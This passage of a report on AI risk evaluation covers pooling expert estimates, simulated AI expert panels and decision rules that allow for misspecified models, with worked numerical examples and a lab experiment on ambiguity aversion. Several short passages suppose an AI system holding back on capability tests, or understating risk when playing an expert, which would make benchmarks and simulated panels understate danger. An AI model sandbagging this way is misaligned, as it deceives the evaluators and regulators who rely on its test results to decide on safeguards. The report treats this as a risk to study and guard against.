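which gives 1 to 21, or a probability of 4.5%. Both answers are below the 8% needed to justify the cheaper safeguards. If the second expert said 15% instead of 10%, the linear pool would give 8.5% and the geometric pool 5.7%, and the choice of rule would decide whether the developer should use them.

The linear pool is the right rule if the evaluator thinks one of the experts has the correct model and weights each expert by the probability that it is theirs, because the rule then follows from the ordinary rules of probability. The geometric pool makes more sense if the experts have interpreted the same evidence with random errors that tend to multiply the odds up or down. But it gives great influence to anyone who is nearly certain, and an expert who says zero makes the pooled estimate zero whatever the others think. If one expert says 0.01% and the other says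 10%, then with equal weights the linear pool gives 5% and the geometric pool gives 0.3%.

When experts estimate a quantity, one very high figure can dominate the arithmetic mean. If eight experts expect 10 attackers and a ninth expects 1,000, the arithmetic mean is 120 and the geometric mean is about 17. Before choosing between the two means, an evaluator should find out why the ninth expert disagrees.

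Unlike the geometric pool, the linear pool also depends on whether the evaluator pools before or after the experts update on new evidence. Suppose both experts see a result that is four times as likely if the capability is present, so each multiplies her odds by four. The geometric pool gives 16% in either order. The linear pool gives 20.3% if the evaluator pools first and 19.2% if the experts update first. The two linear answers agree only if the evaluator also shifts weight towards the expert who had given the result the higher probability, as Bayesian model averaging would.

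Neither rule is suitable when the experts have independent evidence. Suppose both experts put the chance of the capability at 20%, and two separate tests then lowered one estimate to 10% and the other to 2%. Someone who knew both results should estimate 0.9%, because each result is evidence against the capability. If both experts had instead started at 1%, the same final estimates would mean that both results were evidence for the capability, and the combined estimate would be 18%. The evaluator therefore needs to ask what the experts believed beforehand and what changed their minds.

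Performance weighting is a linear pool whose weights come from a test of the experts. In Cooke's classical model, another of the three procedures that Hanea and colleagues reviewed, the experts also answer questions whose answers the analyst knows. They receive weight if their ranges contain the truth about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be informative. In the running case, the expert who says 10% would need more than three quarters of the weight to bring the pool above 8%.

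Weighting experts by their performance on test questions is defensible if those questions call for the same kind of judgement as the real one. An evaluator can test an expert's predictions of benchmark scores, but someone who predicts those well may know little about criminals. The weights may also make little difference. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) re-examined a 2019 study in which experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. For 2050 under high warming, the study's performance-weighted median was close to the median they obtained by weighting its experts equally.

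### Errors that a whole panel shares

Averaging reduces the errors that differ from expert to expert, but it leaves untouched any error they have in common. The formula that corrected for dependent trials shows how quickly the benefit of extra experts runs out. If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, nine experts are worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8

independent ones, and no number of additional experts with the same correlation would be worth more than two. Like a weighted average of fitted curves, a linear or geometric pool also can't fall outside the range of the estimates it combines.

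An earlier study that Lorenz and Fritz describe provides some evidence of shared error. Two panels of human experts estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with help from AI systems at five capability levels. One panel's estimates were systematically lower, by 16.6 percentage points on average, so at least one panel's pooled estimates must have been wrong by 8.3 points or more on average. Random differences between small groups may explain part of the gap, but a reader who saw only one panel's average would not know that another panel had reached a different one.

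A larger panel gives a more stable average, though not necessarily a more accurate one. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), assuming organisations and governments added no new AI safeguards. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

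The interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. If such experts tend to share a mistaken view of AI, the new sample would share it too. Saeri and colleagues call their figures expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and nobody can check them against the full outcome until 2030. Forecasting tournaments have given much lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they defined a catastrophe as requiring 800 million deaths rather than one million, so the gap is little evidence of who is right.

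Experts with outdated knowledge could share an error in the other direction. Many of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor reviewed tested outdated systems, and experts who formed their views from these papers could all underestimate current ones. Consulting more such experts would make the underestimate look more reliable without correcting it.

The cyber risk models share a weakness of this kind. They treat benchmark results as accurate, so if testers failed to draw out a system's full abilities, or the system held back, every model that used the results would understate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility, if included, would outweigh every other uncertain number.

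### Asking about what the model leaves out

An evaluator can ask experts directly about these gaps, but "Is the model wrong?" is too vague. Hanea and colleagues think structured procedures should include only questions that someone could in principle check. The evaluator could instead ask how likely it is that average yearly losses over the next five years will fall outside the model's range.

Some gaps have a natural place in the calculation. If an attacker can get in by several independent routes, the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the chance that they all fail. Risk analysts can add a "leak" term, ℓ, for routes that nobody has listed:

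P(success) = 1 − (1 − ℓ)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

If two routes have success rates of 10% and 5%, the total chance of success is 14.5%. Adding a 5% leak, the chance of success by an unlisted route, raises the total to 18.8%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they had not included every route. An expert could estimate the leak by considering how many past attacks used a method that an earlier list would have missed.

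A leak accounts for a route missing from the risk model, but not for a test that misled everyone. To account for such a test, the evaluator can ask each expert for the two inputs to Ord and colleagues' formula and have them count only flaws in the risk model large enough to change the decision.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first expert in the running case sees a 5% chance of such a flaw and would then put the capability at 20%. The second sees a 15% chance and would put it at 50%. Their overall estimates are

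0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 50% = 16%

The linear pool is now 9.5%, enough to justify safeguards that cost 8 units, while the geometric pool is 7.0%, which isn't. Neither would justify safeguards that cost 12 units.

Before using these figures, the evaluator should check that the original 2% and 10% assumed the model was sound. If an expert distrusted the test and had already raised her estimate, the formula would count her doubt twice. How people respond to conflicting experts depends on their attitude, as does whether a single probability can express the experts' own uncertainty.

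Experts may be no better at judging the chance that a model is flawed than at judging the risk, so it would help to ask them what they would expect to see if the model were right. Murray and colleagues' ransomware model implies that once AI systems can solve every task in BountyBench, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks. The researchers think companies that track cybercrime should be able to see this increase. If it didn't appear, that would be evidence against the model, although better defences could hide it. The researchers also plan to register predictions before studies that compare people working with and without AI.

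### Who counts as an expert

The cyber study needed people who understood both AI and criminal hacking, but few people do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed whom to ask instead. Some thought good general forecasters could match subject specialists on certain questions. Others doubted they could do so on new and highly technical ones, such as how much a particular AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

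The participants considered specialists' judgements the most valid, provided that the specialists also understood AI. But Hanea and colleagues cite research that found no correlation between the quality of people's judgements about uncertain facts and their credentials or their colleagues' recommendations. The two views are compatible, because an expert needs to understand the question, but among people who do, a distinguished career is a poor guide to who will answer it best. Hanea and colleagues recommend recruiting people with varied backgrounds and report that 5 to 12 experts are usually enough for a fairly stable average.

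By that standard, the cyber study's panel of nine was large enough. A more serious concern is that 34 of the 43 people invited did not take part. Busy practitioners may have been less willing to give weeks of their time, and they could see criminals differently from the people who took part.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest that evaluators rely on experts partly because existing tests measure the wrong things. If so, some of the effort of finding better experts would be more useful in developing tests that resemble real attacks.

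### Simulated experts

Because human panels are slow and costly, several researchers have tried replacing them with AI systems that answer in an expert's role, such as that of a malware analyst. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in five such roles for the eight kinds of attack that the human panel did not cover.

The simulated panel also assessed the ransomware case, as the human panel had. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, so the human panel's estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times higher than the simulated panel's. The simulated experts' estimates were also closer to each other than the human experts' were, and sometimes implied that a more capable system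 would help attackers less.

The comparison can't show which panel was closer to the truth, so Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's success rate on a hacking benchmark, showed a simulated panel the other systems' results, and asked it to estimate the hidden rate. The table gives the average error in percentage points for panels run on two systems.

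| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel | Guessing the average of the other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The correlations between estimates and true scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym became negative. The panels were therefore using what they knew about particular systems, which helps predict a benchmark score but may not help estimate the number of ransomware gangs. Each panel answered only once, so the test did not show whether discussion improves the estimates.

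The panels were less reliable at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On CyberGym, they made their largest errors when the hidden system had outperformed every system they could see, which is the situation an evaluator faces when assessing a new leading system.

Five characters played by one AI system are also not five independent experts. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, initial estimates differed by 2.4 points between characters on the same system and by 4.8 points between systems playing the same character. After discussion, the gap between characters shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between systems hardly changed. A panel's final agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and the disagreement between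 systems.

The ransomware study also produced a case of shared error. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment among them is $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by these victims, but in both panels four of the five simulated experts started from the average over all victims, which is $165,000. Pooling could not correct a misreading that most of the panel shared. Lorenz and Fritz found the error by reading the experts' reasoning, and when they reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

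Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that simulated experts lack a record of accuracy. Jackson and colleagues add that the estimates come from the same kind of AI system whose danger is in question. A system that held back on a capability test might also understate the risk when playing an expert, and then both sources of evidence would be wrong at once. Policymakers may also trust a simulated panel less than an equally accurate human one.

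A stronger reason to use simulated panels is that they are easy to repeat. An evaluator can vary the wording, assumptions or evidence and see which changes affect the answer. When Lorenz and Fritz added recent observations to the ice-sheet briefing, the GPT-5.1 panel's medians fell by 11% to 28%. Evaluators could also use a trial run to find ambiguous questions before nine experts spend weeks answering them.

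## Choosing a decision rule that allows for missing models

An evaluator can keep the 2% and 10% models separate, instead of pooling their estimates into one number, and use a decision rule that takes both into account. One family of rules also allows for models that nobody has stated. Each rule below gives ordinary release a value in units of loss, which the developer compares with the 8 or 12 units lost by using stronger safeguards. The calculations assume that the units reflect how bad each outcome is, so a loss of 100 is ten times as bad as a loss of 10.

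### Three rules for the stated models

The standard rule in economics is to minimise expected loss, averaged over the models:

V = w₁E₁[L] + w₂E₂[L]

Here E₁[L] and E₂[L] are the expected losses from ordinary release under the two models, and the weights *w* add up to 1. With equal weights, V is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so the developer releases the system at either cost. An evaluator who doubts both models can't read a model's weight as the probability that the model is correct. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest reading it as how strongly she believes that the model fits the truth best.

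Leonard Savage gave this rule its classic defence in 1954. He listed conditions that reasonable choices seem to satisfy, and proved that anyone who satisfies them acts as if she had a single set of probabilities and maximised expected utility. Daniel Ellsberg replied with another urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of probabilities justifies both. In each case, they choose the bet whose odds they know. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* defends these choices as reasonable, at least when the stakes are high.

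The worst-case rule allows them. The statistician Abraham Wald worked with this rule in 1950, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied axioms for it in 1989. It values each option by its worst expected result under any stated model:

V = max(E₁[L], E₂[L])

Economists usually call the rule max-min because they state it in gains. Ordinary release now has a value of 10, so the developer chooses safeguards if they cost 8 and ordinary release if they cost 12. The weights don't affect this value. It would still be 10 even if the evidence favoured the 2% model a hundred to one, as long as the other model stayed on the list. *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree* (Athanassoglou and Bosetti, 2014) describes a climate study in which one imagined expert expected moderate damage and another a catastrophe. Worst-case reasoning led to the emissions path that would be best if the pessimist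 were right.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a compromise in 2005, known as the smooth rule. It keeps the weights but adds something for disagreement between the models. In its exponential version,

V = ξ log(w₁e^(E₁[L]/ξ) + w₂e^(E₂[L]/ξ))

where log is the natural logarithm and a lower ξ means more aversion to disagreement. With equal weights and ξ = 10, the value is 10 × log(0.5e^0.2 + 0.5e^1) = 6.8. With ξ = 2 it is 8.7, which is enough to justify the 8-unit safeguards. The choice changes when ξ is about 3.3.

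We can get the same figures by imagining an opponent who moves weight towards the 10% model, and subtracting a penalty for the move from the expected loss. When ξ is 2, he raises that model's weight from 50% to 98%, which brings the expected loss to 9.9, and the penalty is 1.2. The smooth rule therefore protects the evaluator against having chosen the wrong weights. But however averse she is, the value never exceeds 10, so she never chooses the 12-unit safeguards.

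### Considering models that nobody has stated

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues let the imaginary opponent change the probabilities themselves. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent trace this approach to robust control theory, which they bring into statistical decision theory. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) explains that the opponent's malice is only a way to test how fragile a decision is.

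Written in losses, the rule is

V = maxₚ { Eₚ[L] − λ × R(p, nearest stated model) }

The opponent may choose any probability *p*, stated or not, but he pays a penalty that grows with its distance from the nearest stated model. The parameter λ sets the price of distance, so a low λ means great fear of misspecification. (It is unrelated to the λ in METR's noise adjustment.)

The rule allows several measures of distance. The most convenient is relative entropy, another name for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. When the capability is either present or absent, and the stated model gives it a probability of *q*,

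R(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The table shows what the opponent can achieve in the running case when λ is 100. The nearest stated model is always the 10% one.

| Probability he chooses | Expected loss from release | Penalty | Loss minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 15% | 15 | 1.2 | 13.8 |
| 20% | 20 | 4.4 | 15.6 |
| 23.2% | 23.2 | 7.3 | 15.9 |
| 30% | 30 | 15.4 | 14.6 |
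| 50% | 50 | 51.1 | −1.1 |

His best choice is 23.2%, because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the expected loss. Ordinary release is therefore as bad as a certain loss of 15.9 units, so the developer chooses the safeguards even if they mean a loss of 12 units. The 15% figure, which nobody had argued for, would have been enough to lead to the same choice.

With relative entropy there is a shortcut that needs only the stated models:

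V = max over stated q of λ log(1 − q + q × e^(100/λ))

The 100 in the exponent is the loss if the capability is present. With λ = 100, the 10% model gives 100 × log(0.9 + 0.1 × 2.718) = 100 × 0.1586 = 15.9. The 2% model gives only 3.4, so the rule uses 15.9. With λ = 500, the 10% model gives 500 × log(0.9 + 0.1 × 1.221) = 10.9. The larger penalty on distance means the opponent raises the probability only from 10% to 11.9%, and the developer goes back to ordinary release when safeguards carry a loss of 12. The choice changes when λ is about 250.

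| Rule | Value of ordinary release | Choice if safeguards cost 8 | Choice if safeguards cost 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 6 | Release | Release |
| Smooth, ξ = 10 | 6.8 | Release | Release |
| Smooth, ξ = 2 | 8.7 | Safeguards | Release |
| Worst stated model | 10 | Safeguards | Release |
| Misspecification, λ = 500 | 10.9 | Safeguards | Release |
| Misspecification, λ = 100 | 15.9 | Safeguards | Safeguards |

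In the last row, the evaluator fears that each model is wrong and also takes the worse of the two results. Lanzani keeps the fear but averages the results. With λ = 100 and equal weights, the average is (3.4 + 15.9)/2 = 9.6, which no longer justifies safeguards that cost 12 units. At that cost, fear of missing models would change the developer's decision only if it were much stronger, with λ below about 68.

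The rule also protects only against errors of limited size. The opponent multiplies the odds of the capability by e^(100/λ), which is 2.7 when λ is 100. That raises a probability of 10% to 23%, but 0.1% to only 0.27%. If every stated model gives the capability no chance at all, so does the rule. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging might take seriously an 80% chance of the capability. Moving the opponent's probability from 10% to 80% would require a λ of about 28, and the value of release would then be 42. At λ = 100, the rule protects her against moderately wrong models, but her estimate could be much further off if a test missed the capability completely.

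### The axioms

A developer must choose an option even when the models disagree about which is better. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore give the decision-maker two preferences. Her mental preference covers only the comparisons she can defend to others and can leave a pair of options unranked. Her behavioural preference governs what she does, so it must rank every pair.

In their theory, one option ranks above another in the mental preference only if it does at least as well under every stated model, after allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose safeguards carry a loss of 12 units. With λ = 500, the adjusted expected loss from release is 2.2 under the 2% model and 10.9 under the 10% model. Both are below 12, so she can defend release. With λ = 100, the losses are 3.4 and 15.9. Release is then better than safeguards under the 2% model but worse under the 10% model,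 so she can't defend either option against the other.

Two axioms connect the preferences. Consistency requires her to act on her mental preference whenever it ranks the options, so with λ = 500 she must release. Caution requires her to take a sure result over an uncertain one unless she can defend the uncertain one. With λ = 100, she must choose safeguards because their cost is certain. Caution makes the rule take the maximum over the stated models. If she gives up caution but keeps the other axioms, she can combine the models' results in a less extreme way, as Lanzani does.

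Two more axioms give the stated models their special status. The first requires her to be indifferent between two options in her mental preference if they are certain to have the same result under every stated model. The opponent therefore can't give any chance to something that all the stated models rule out. The second requires her to accept a sure loss to avoid a larger expected loss under any stated model or mixture of them. The expected loss from release is 10 under the 10% model, so she must accept a sure loss of 9 to avoid it. The expected loss would be 50 under an unstructured model that uses 50%, but that doesn't oblige her to accept a sure loss of 49.

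The theory also relaxes independence, the condition that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which one is better. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues keep only a weak version. Adding the same sure loss to both options still can't change her choice, but scaling both up can. With λ = 500, she accepts release when the possible loss is 100 and the safeguards cost 12. If all the stakes triple, she rates release as equal to a sure loss of 39.5, while the safeguards cost 36, so she prefers the safeguards.

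They prove that any stronger version of independence they consider would make the decision-maker ignore misspecification, so this dependence on scale is not necessarily a defect. In particular, if her choices never depended on scale in this way, she would have to use the worst-case rule over the stated models.

### Why the worst stated case is not cautious enough

The worst-case rule makes no allowance for the stated models all being wrong, even though it sounds very pessimistic. When the safeguards cost 12 units, release is the better choice under both models, so the rule recommends it, however poor the evidence for both models. In the formula above, the rule corresponds to an infinite λ, which penalizes any unstated probability so heavily that the opponent never uses one.

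Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a decision-maker neutral to misspecification if she always follows the stated models when they agree about which option is better. They prove that, under their axioms, such a person must use the worst-case rule. She makes the same choices whether she is sure that one of the models is correct or accepts that all of them could be wrong and doesn't care. The smooth rule also doesn't account for the possibility that all the stated models are wrong, because it allows for different weights on those models but includes no others.

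A person who fears misspecification can still use a ranking on which the models agree, though she distrusts their exact probabilities. If every stated model assigns one system a higher probability than another of having the capability, and the losses are the same for both, the relative-entropy rule also treats the first as at least as dangerous.

### A penalty with no agreed value

In the running case, everything turns on whether λ is above or below 250, and no theorem says which it should be. The measure of distance is a further choice. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give an alternative, the Gini index, which leads to a simple formula when λ is large enough:

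V = max over stated models of { expected loss + variance/(2λ) }

Under the 10% model, the variance is 100² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 900. With λ = 100, the value is 10 + 900/200 = 14.5 instead of 15.9, and if the cost is 12, the choice changes at λ = 225. The measure of distance therefore matters much less here than the size of the penalty.

The evaluator can convert λ into a probability before discussing it with her colleagues. When λ is 250, the opponent raises the probability from 10% to about 14%. She can then ask whether they want protection against a true probability of about 14%, which is easier to answer than whether λ should be 250.

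The evaluator can also limit the distance directly. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, set a maximum relative entropy and let the opponent move freely within it. A limit of about 0.012 would let him raise the figure from 10% to 15%, so release would have a value of 15. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, combine a penalty with firm constraints, for cases where a researcher trusts part of her model. If the evaluator were confident that the true figure could not exceed 12%, then even with λ = 100 the value would be 11.8, and the developer would release at a cost of 12.

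Andrews and colleagues also show that the value of V tells her something whatever her taste for caution. For every probability *p*,

true expected loss ≤ V + λ × R(p, nearest stated model)

With λ = 100, if the true probability were 30%, the bound would be 15.9 + 15.4 = 31.3, and the true expected loss would be 30. Choosing the option with the lowest V therefore gives her the lowest guarantee of this kind. A different λ gives a different guarantee, so she can use the bound to understand what λ does but not to choose its value.

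Lanzani has the decision-maker make the same kind of choice many times and adjust λ as she learns. Her fear of misspecification falls when her models explain the results well compared with unstructured alternatives. Lanzani wanted this adjustment to meet two standards. If all the models are wrong, her average payoff should not fall below what she could have guaranteed. If one of them is right, she should have no regrets in the long run. He proves that only an adjustment equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test, a standard statistical comparison of how well models fit, meets both standards. Neither ordinary expected utility nor a fixed λ meets both.

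His result is the best answer so far to the complaint that λ is arbitrary, but it requires many repeated choices with visible outcomes. A developer releases few systems and may never learn whether one of them had the capability. His result also requires outcomes that would expose a bad model. If a system held back on every test, a model of its test performance could fit the data well, and the evaluator would become less worried that the model was wrong when they should have become more worried.

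Lanzani finds that even the well-designed adjustment can produce cycles. In his example, a central bank's models fit the results of a conservative policy well, so the bank grows more confident in them and tries a more aggressive policy. The models fit the results of that policy badly, and the bank returns to the conservative one. A developer could go through the same cycle if it relaxed its safeguards after a quiet period that the safeguards had produced.

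Andrews and colleagues look for methods that work reasonably well whatever the right degree of aversion is. For problems with one unknown parameter and one condition linking it to the data, they find that two simple classes of rules adapt almost as well as far more flexible ones. Both classes are for estimating a quantity when overestimating it is as bad as underestimating it. The two errors are not equally bad in a release decision, so the result is encouraging but doesn't supply a λ for one.

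Anyone who rejects these rules as a theory of rational choice can still use them to test a recommendation. Athanassoglou and Bosetti suggest this use to sceptics of their own method, which starts with equal weights on all experts, lets the weights vary within a set distance of that starting point, and calculates the best and worst expected results. When they applied it to experts' forecasts about solar power, the results suggested that doubling the European Union's research spending would probably pay off even after allowing for the experts' disagreement.

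They also give an example of how the method can fail. If one expert says a container of water is freezing and another says it is boiling, giving them nearly equal weight can only produce an estimate of tepid water. An evaluator who knows that one of two very different models is right should therefore allow either model to receive all the weight.

### Adding a catch-all model instead

A Bayesian can object that none of this is necessary, because she can assign a probability to the missing models, as in the calculation that produced 10.4%. If she assigns a 20% chance to both models being wrong, and a 55% chance to the capability in that case, her estimate rises from 6% to 15.8%. The value she places on release is then almost exactly what the misspecification rule gives when λ is 100. Her colleagues can question the 20% and the 55% separately, which they can't do with λ.

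One reply is that she has no basis for those numbers. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* reports an argument by Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler that any prior is partly arbitrary when neither relevant frequencies nor symmetry can justify it. They think it may be more rational to admit this than to choose a number for the sake of coherence. But this objection is weak coming from a defender of λ, because the choice of λ is also partly arbitrary.

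Lanzani replies that people who maximise expected utility with wrong models can do worse in the long run than a safe option would have guaranteed. This is a good argument against ignoring misspecification, but it has less force against someone who has included a catch-all, since she isn't ignoring it.

The two approaches differ more clearly when an evaluator judges several options. Suppose the developer could also cancel the release, which would lose 12 units if the capability were absent and nothing if it were present. When the evaluator judges cancellation with λ = 100, the opponent wants the capability to be absent. He therefore starts from the 2% model and moves slightly below it, which gives cancellation a value of 11.8. The evaluator acts as if the capability were 23% likely when she judges release and less than 2% likely when she judges cancellation. A Bayesian with a catch-all would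 use the same probability for both.

Defenders of robust rules would say these figures test each option against the errors that would make it perform worst, and don't represent beliefs. That is coherent, but it makes the rule's recommendations harder to explain to a board or a regulator. For a single release decision, a catch-all is clearer whenever the evaluator can defend even a rough range for its two numbers. The robust rule is more useful when she can't, or when she wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on those numbers.

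With only one stated model, the relative-entropy formula is identical to the formula for someone who trusts the model fully and has a particular kind of risk aversion. An evaluator's refusal to release a system therefore doesn't show by itself whether she distrusts the 10% estimate or dislikes large losses.

### Counting the same caution twice

An evaluator may already have raised her estimates to allow for missing models before she applies a cautious rule. One of the experts in the previous section moved from 10% to 16% because she saw a 15% chance of a serious flaw. At 16%, the ordinary expected loss from release is 16. If she had kept the 10% and used the misspecification rule with λ = 100, she would have got 15.9. If she applies the rule to the 16%, she gets 24.3, and would pay for safeguards that neither adjustment could justify alone.

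Theory helps somewhat to keep the adjustments separate. Under the main rule of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, a person who is more averse to misspecification is automatically more averse to uncertainty in general. *Misspecification Averse Preferences* (Maselli 2025) provides axioms that let one compare people's aversion to misspecification separately from their aversion to disagreement among the stated models. Van Oosten and Wang use three separate inputs: how likely the evaluator thinks each model is, how much she dislikes not knowing which is right, and how much she fears that all are wrong.

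Separate inputs make double counting easier to notice, but no later parameter can remove caution that an expert has already built into her estimate.

Andrews and colleagues give a reason to build caution into the decision rather than the estimate. They find that, in large samples and when errors in both directions are equally bad, a researcher who fears misspecification but has no particular constraints on its form should still report the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable. She should adjust the estimate, in a specific direction, only when she trusts certain features of the model more than others. The result doesn't cover cases where errors in one direction are worse, but it suggests that general distrust of a model is a poor reason to adjust its estimate.

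Combining the inputs in the wrong order can also cancel some of the caution. With λ = 100, averaging the robust values of the two models gave 9.6. Averaging the models first gives 6%, and applying the same formula to that gives 9.8. The first method therefore makes release look slightly better when the models disagree than when they agree on 6%. Van Oosten and Wang prove a similar result for rules that average robust values within a fixed distance, and conclude that such rules reward ambiguity. Lanzani describes his averaging rule as neutral to ambiguity because it applies no extra penalty for disagreement. The gap in the running case is only 0.2 units, much smaller than the effect of any reasonable change in λ.

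### How the choice is described and when information arrives

Because the misspecification rule responds to scale, the result can depend on how a developer divides up its decisions. Suppose it releases the same system in ten regions, with a tenth of the stakes in each. In each region, the loss is 10 if the capability is present, and safeguards cost 1.2. With λ = 100, ordinary release in one region counts as a loss of 100 × log(0.9 + 0.1e^0.1) = 1.05. This is less than 1.2, so ten managers who decide separately all choose ordinary release. If the developer decides for all ten regions at once, ordinary release counts as a loss of 15.9 and safeguards cost 12, so it chooses the safeguards.

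In the theory, the rule applies to complete consequences, and the managers have left out nine tenths of them. Their decisions all depend on the same fact about the system, so they will all be wrong together. In practice, a company would need to set λ for the whole release and not let each team reuse it on its own part. It would also need to change λ to match if it switched from dollars to millions of dollars. The average and the worst-case rule avoid both problems, because dividing all the stakes by ten divides their values by ten. Economists also have to choose the scale of these parameters in models that unfold over time. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) provides a way to scale them so that they still have an effect in the limiting case.

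Timing creates a problem for the worst-case rule too, as Ellsberg's urn shows. A person who uses that rule strictly prefers the bet on "black or yellow" to the bet on "red or yellow". Suppose that, after the draw, someone will tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win and she has no preference. If it isn't, she would want to switch to the other bet, because black may have no chance at all, while red has at least one chance in three. Whichever she is told, she will no longer prefer the bet she preferred before the announcement.

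A developer could likewise prefer one release plan before a test and want to abandon it after seeing the result, even though it had anticipated that result. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues set this issue aside. In their investment example, the investor commits at the start to a plan that covers what to do after each piece of news. A developer can do something similar by deciding before a test how it will respond to each possible score. The commitment is worth little if the developer can change the plan after seeing the score.

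The problem is smaller when there is only one stated model. Andrews and colleagues note that the relative-entropy rule then satisfies Savage's sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's bets violate. An evaluator who updates that model by Bayes' rule can therefore keep to her plan. The reversals return when she takes the maximum over several models. She could avoid them by averaging the 2% and 10% models first and applying the penalty to the resulting 6%, which gives release a value of 9.8 when λ is 100. That value would still justify safeguards that cost 8 units but not ones that cost 12, so she would give up some of her caution about disagreement to stay consistent over time.

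## Laboratory experiments on attitudes to missing models

Experimenters can measure how much people fear missing models, although theory does not settle how much an evaluator should fear them. They offer bets for real money, change what the bettors know about the odds, and measure how far the value bettors place on the bet falls. The results can show whether people care that a list of models may be incomplete, and how much they would give up to have a complete one, but they can't give a developer the right λ.

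### From Ellsberg's urn to a pile of decks

In the simplest version of Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment, a person can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either of two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other also holds 100 red and black balls, but she doesn't know how many are red. She may choose her colour, so unless she thinks one colour is more likely, both urns give her an even chance. Most people still prefer the urn with the known mixture, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

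The second urn can't test attitudes to misspecification, because the bettor knows all 101 possible mixtures in advance.

Aydogan and colleagues, who believe theirs was the first laboratory experiment on misspecification, replaced the urn with decks of red and black cards and did not reveal how many cards a deck held. In most of their bets, someone would draw a deck from a pile and then a card from that deck. The mixtures of cards that the experimenters described represented structured models.

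| Bet | What the bettor knew |
|---|---|
| Simple risk | The deck is half red and half black. |
| Compound risk | The pile holds two kinds of deck in equal numbers. |
| Model ambiguity | The pile holds the same two kinds of deck in unknown proportions. |
| Misspecification | At least half of the pile consists of those two kinds, in unknown proportions. The rest may or may not include other mixtures. |
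| Unknown composition | Nobody describes the mixture in any deck. |

The compound-risk, ambiguity and misspecification bets each came in two versions. In the 0/100 version, one kind of deck was all red and the other was all black. In the 25/75 version, one kind was 25% black and the other was 75% black.

The main experiment used 125 students at Bocconi University in Italy. For each bet, a student picked a colour and won €20 if the card matched it and nothing if it didn't. If she had no reason to favour either colour, every bet gave her a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of €10. A student who cared only about her overall chance of winning would then value all the bets equally, and any differences would reflect her attitude to uncertainty. An extra experiment supported the assumption that people treat the two colours alike.

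### Reading a premium off a choice list

For each bet, the student made twelve choices between the bet and a sure amount of money. The sure amounts were €0, €1 to €19 in steps of €2, and €20. She would normally prefer the bet to €0 and prefer €20 to the bet, so she would switch to the sure money somewhere in between. Her certainty equivalent, the sure amount she values exactly as much as the bet, must lie between the last amount she refuses and the first one she accepts. Aydogan and colleagues estimate it as the midpoint of those two amounts.

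The table shows how an invented student might choose in the 25/75 version.

| Sure amount | Compound risk | Model ambiguity | Misspecification |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0, €1, €3 | Bet | Bet | Bet |
| €5 | Bet | Bet | Sure money |
| €7 | Bet | Sure money | Sure money |
| €9 and above | Sure money | Sure money | Sure money |
| **Certainty equivalent** | **€8** | **€6** | **€4** |

Her premiums are the differences between these certainty equivalents:

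ambiguity premium = 8 − 6 = €2

misspecification premium = 6 − 4 = €2

Each is 20% of the expected payoff. She also values the compound-risk bet at €2 less than its expected payoff, but that doesn't count as an attitude to unknown probabilities because she knew every probability in that bet. Comparing the ambiguity bet with simple risk instead would have added any dislike of two-stage bets to the ambiguity premium.

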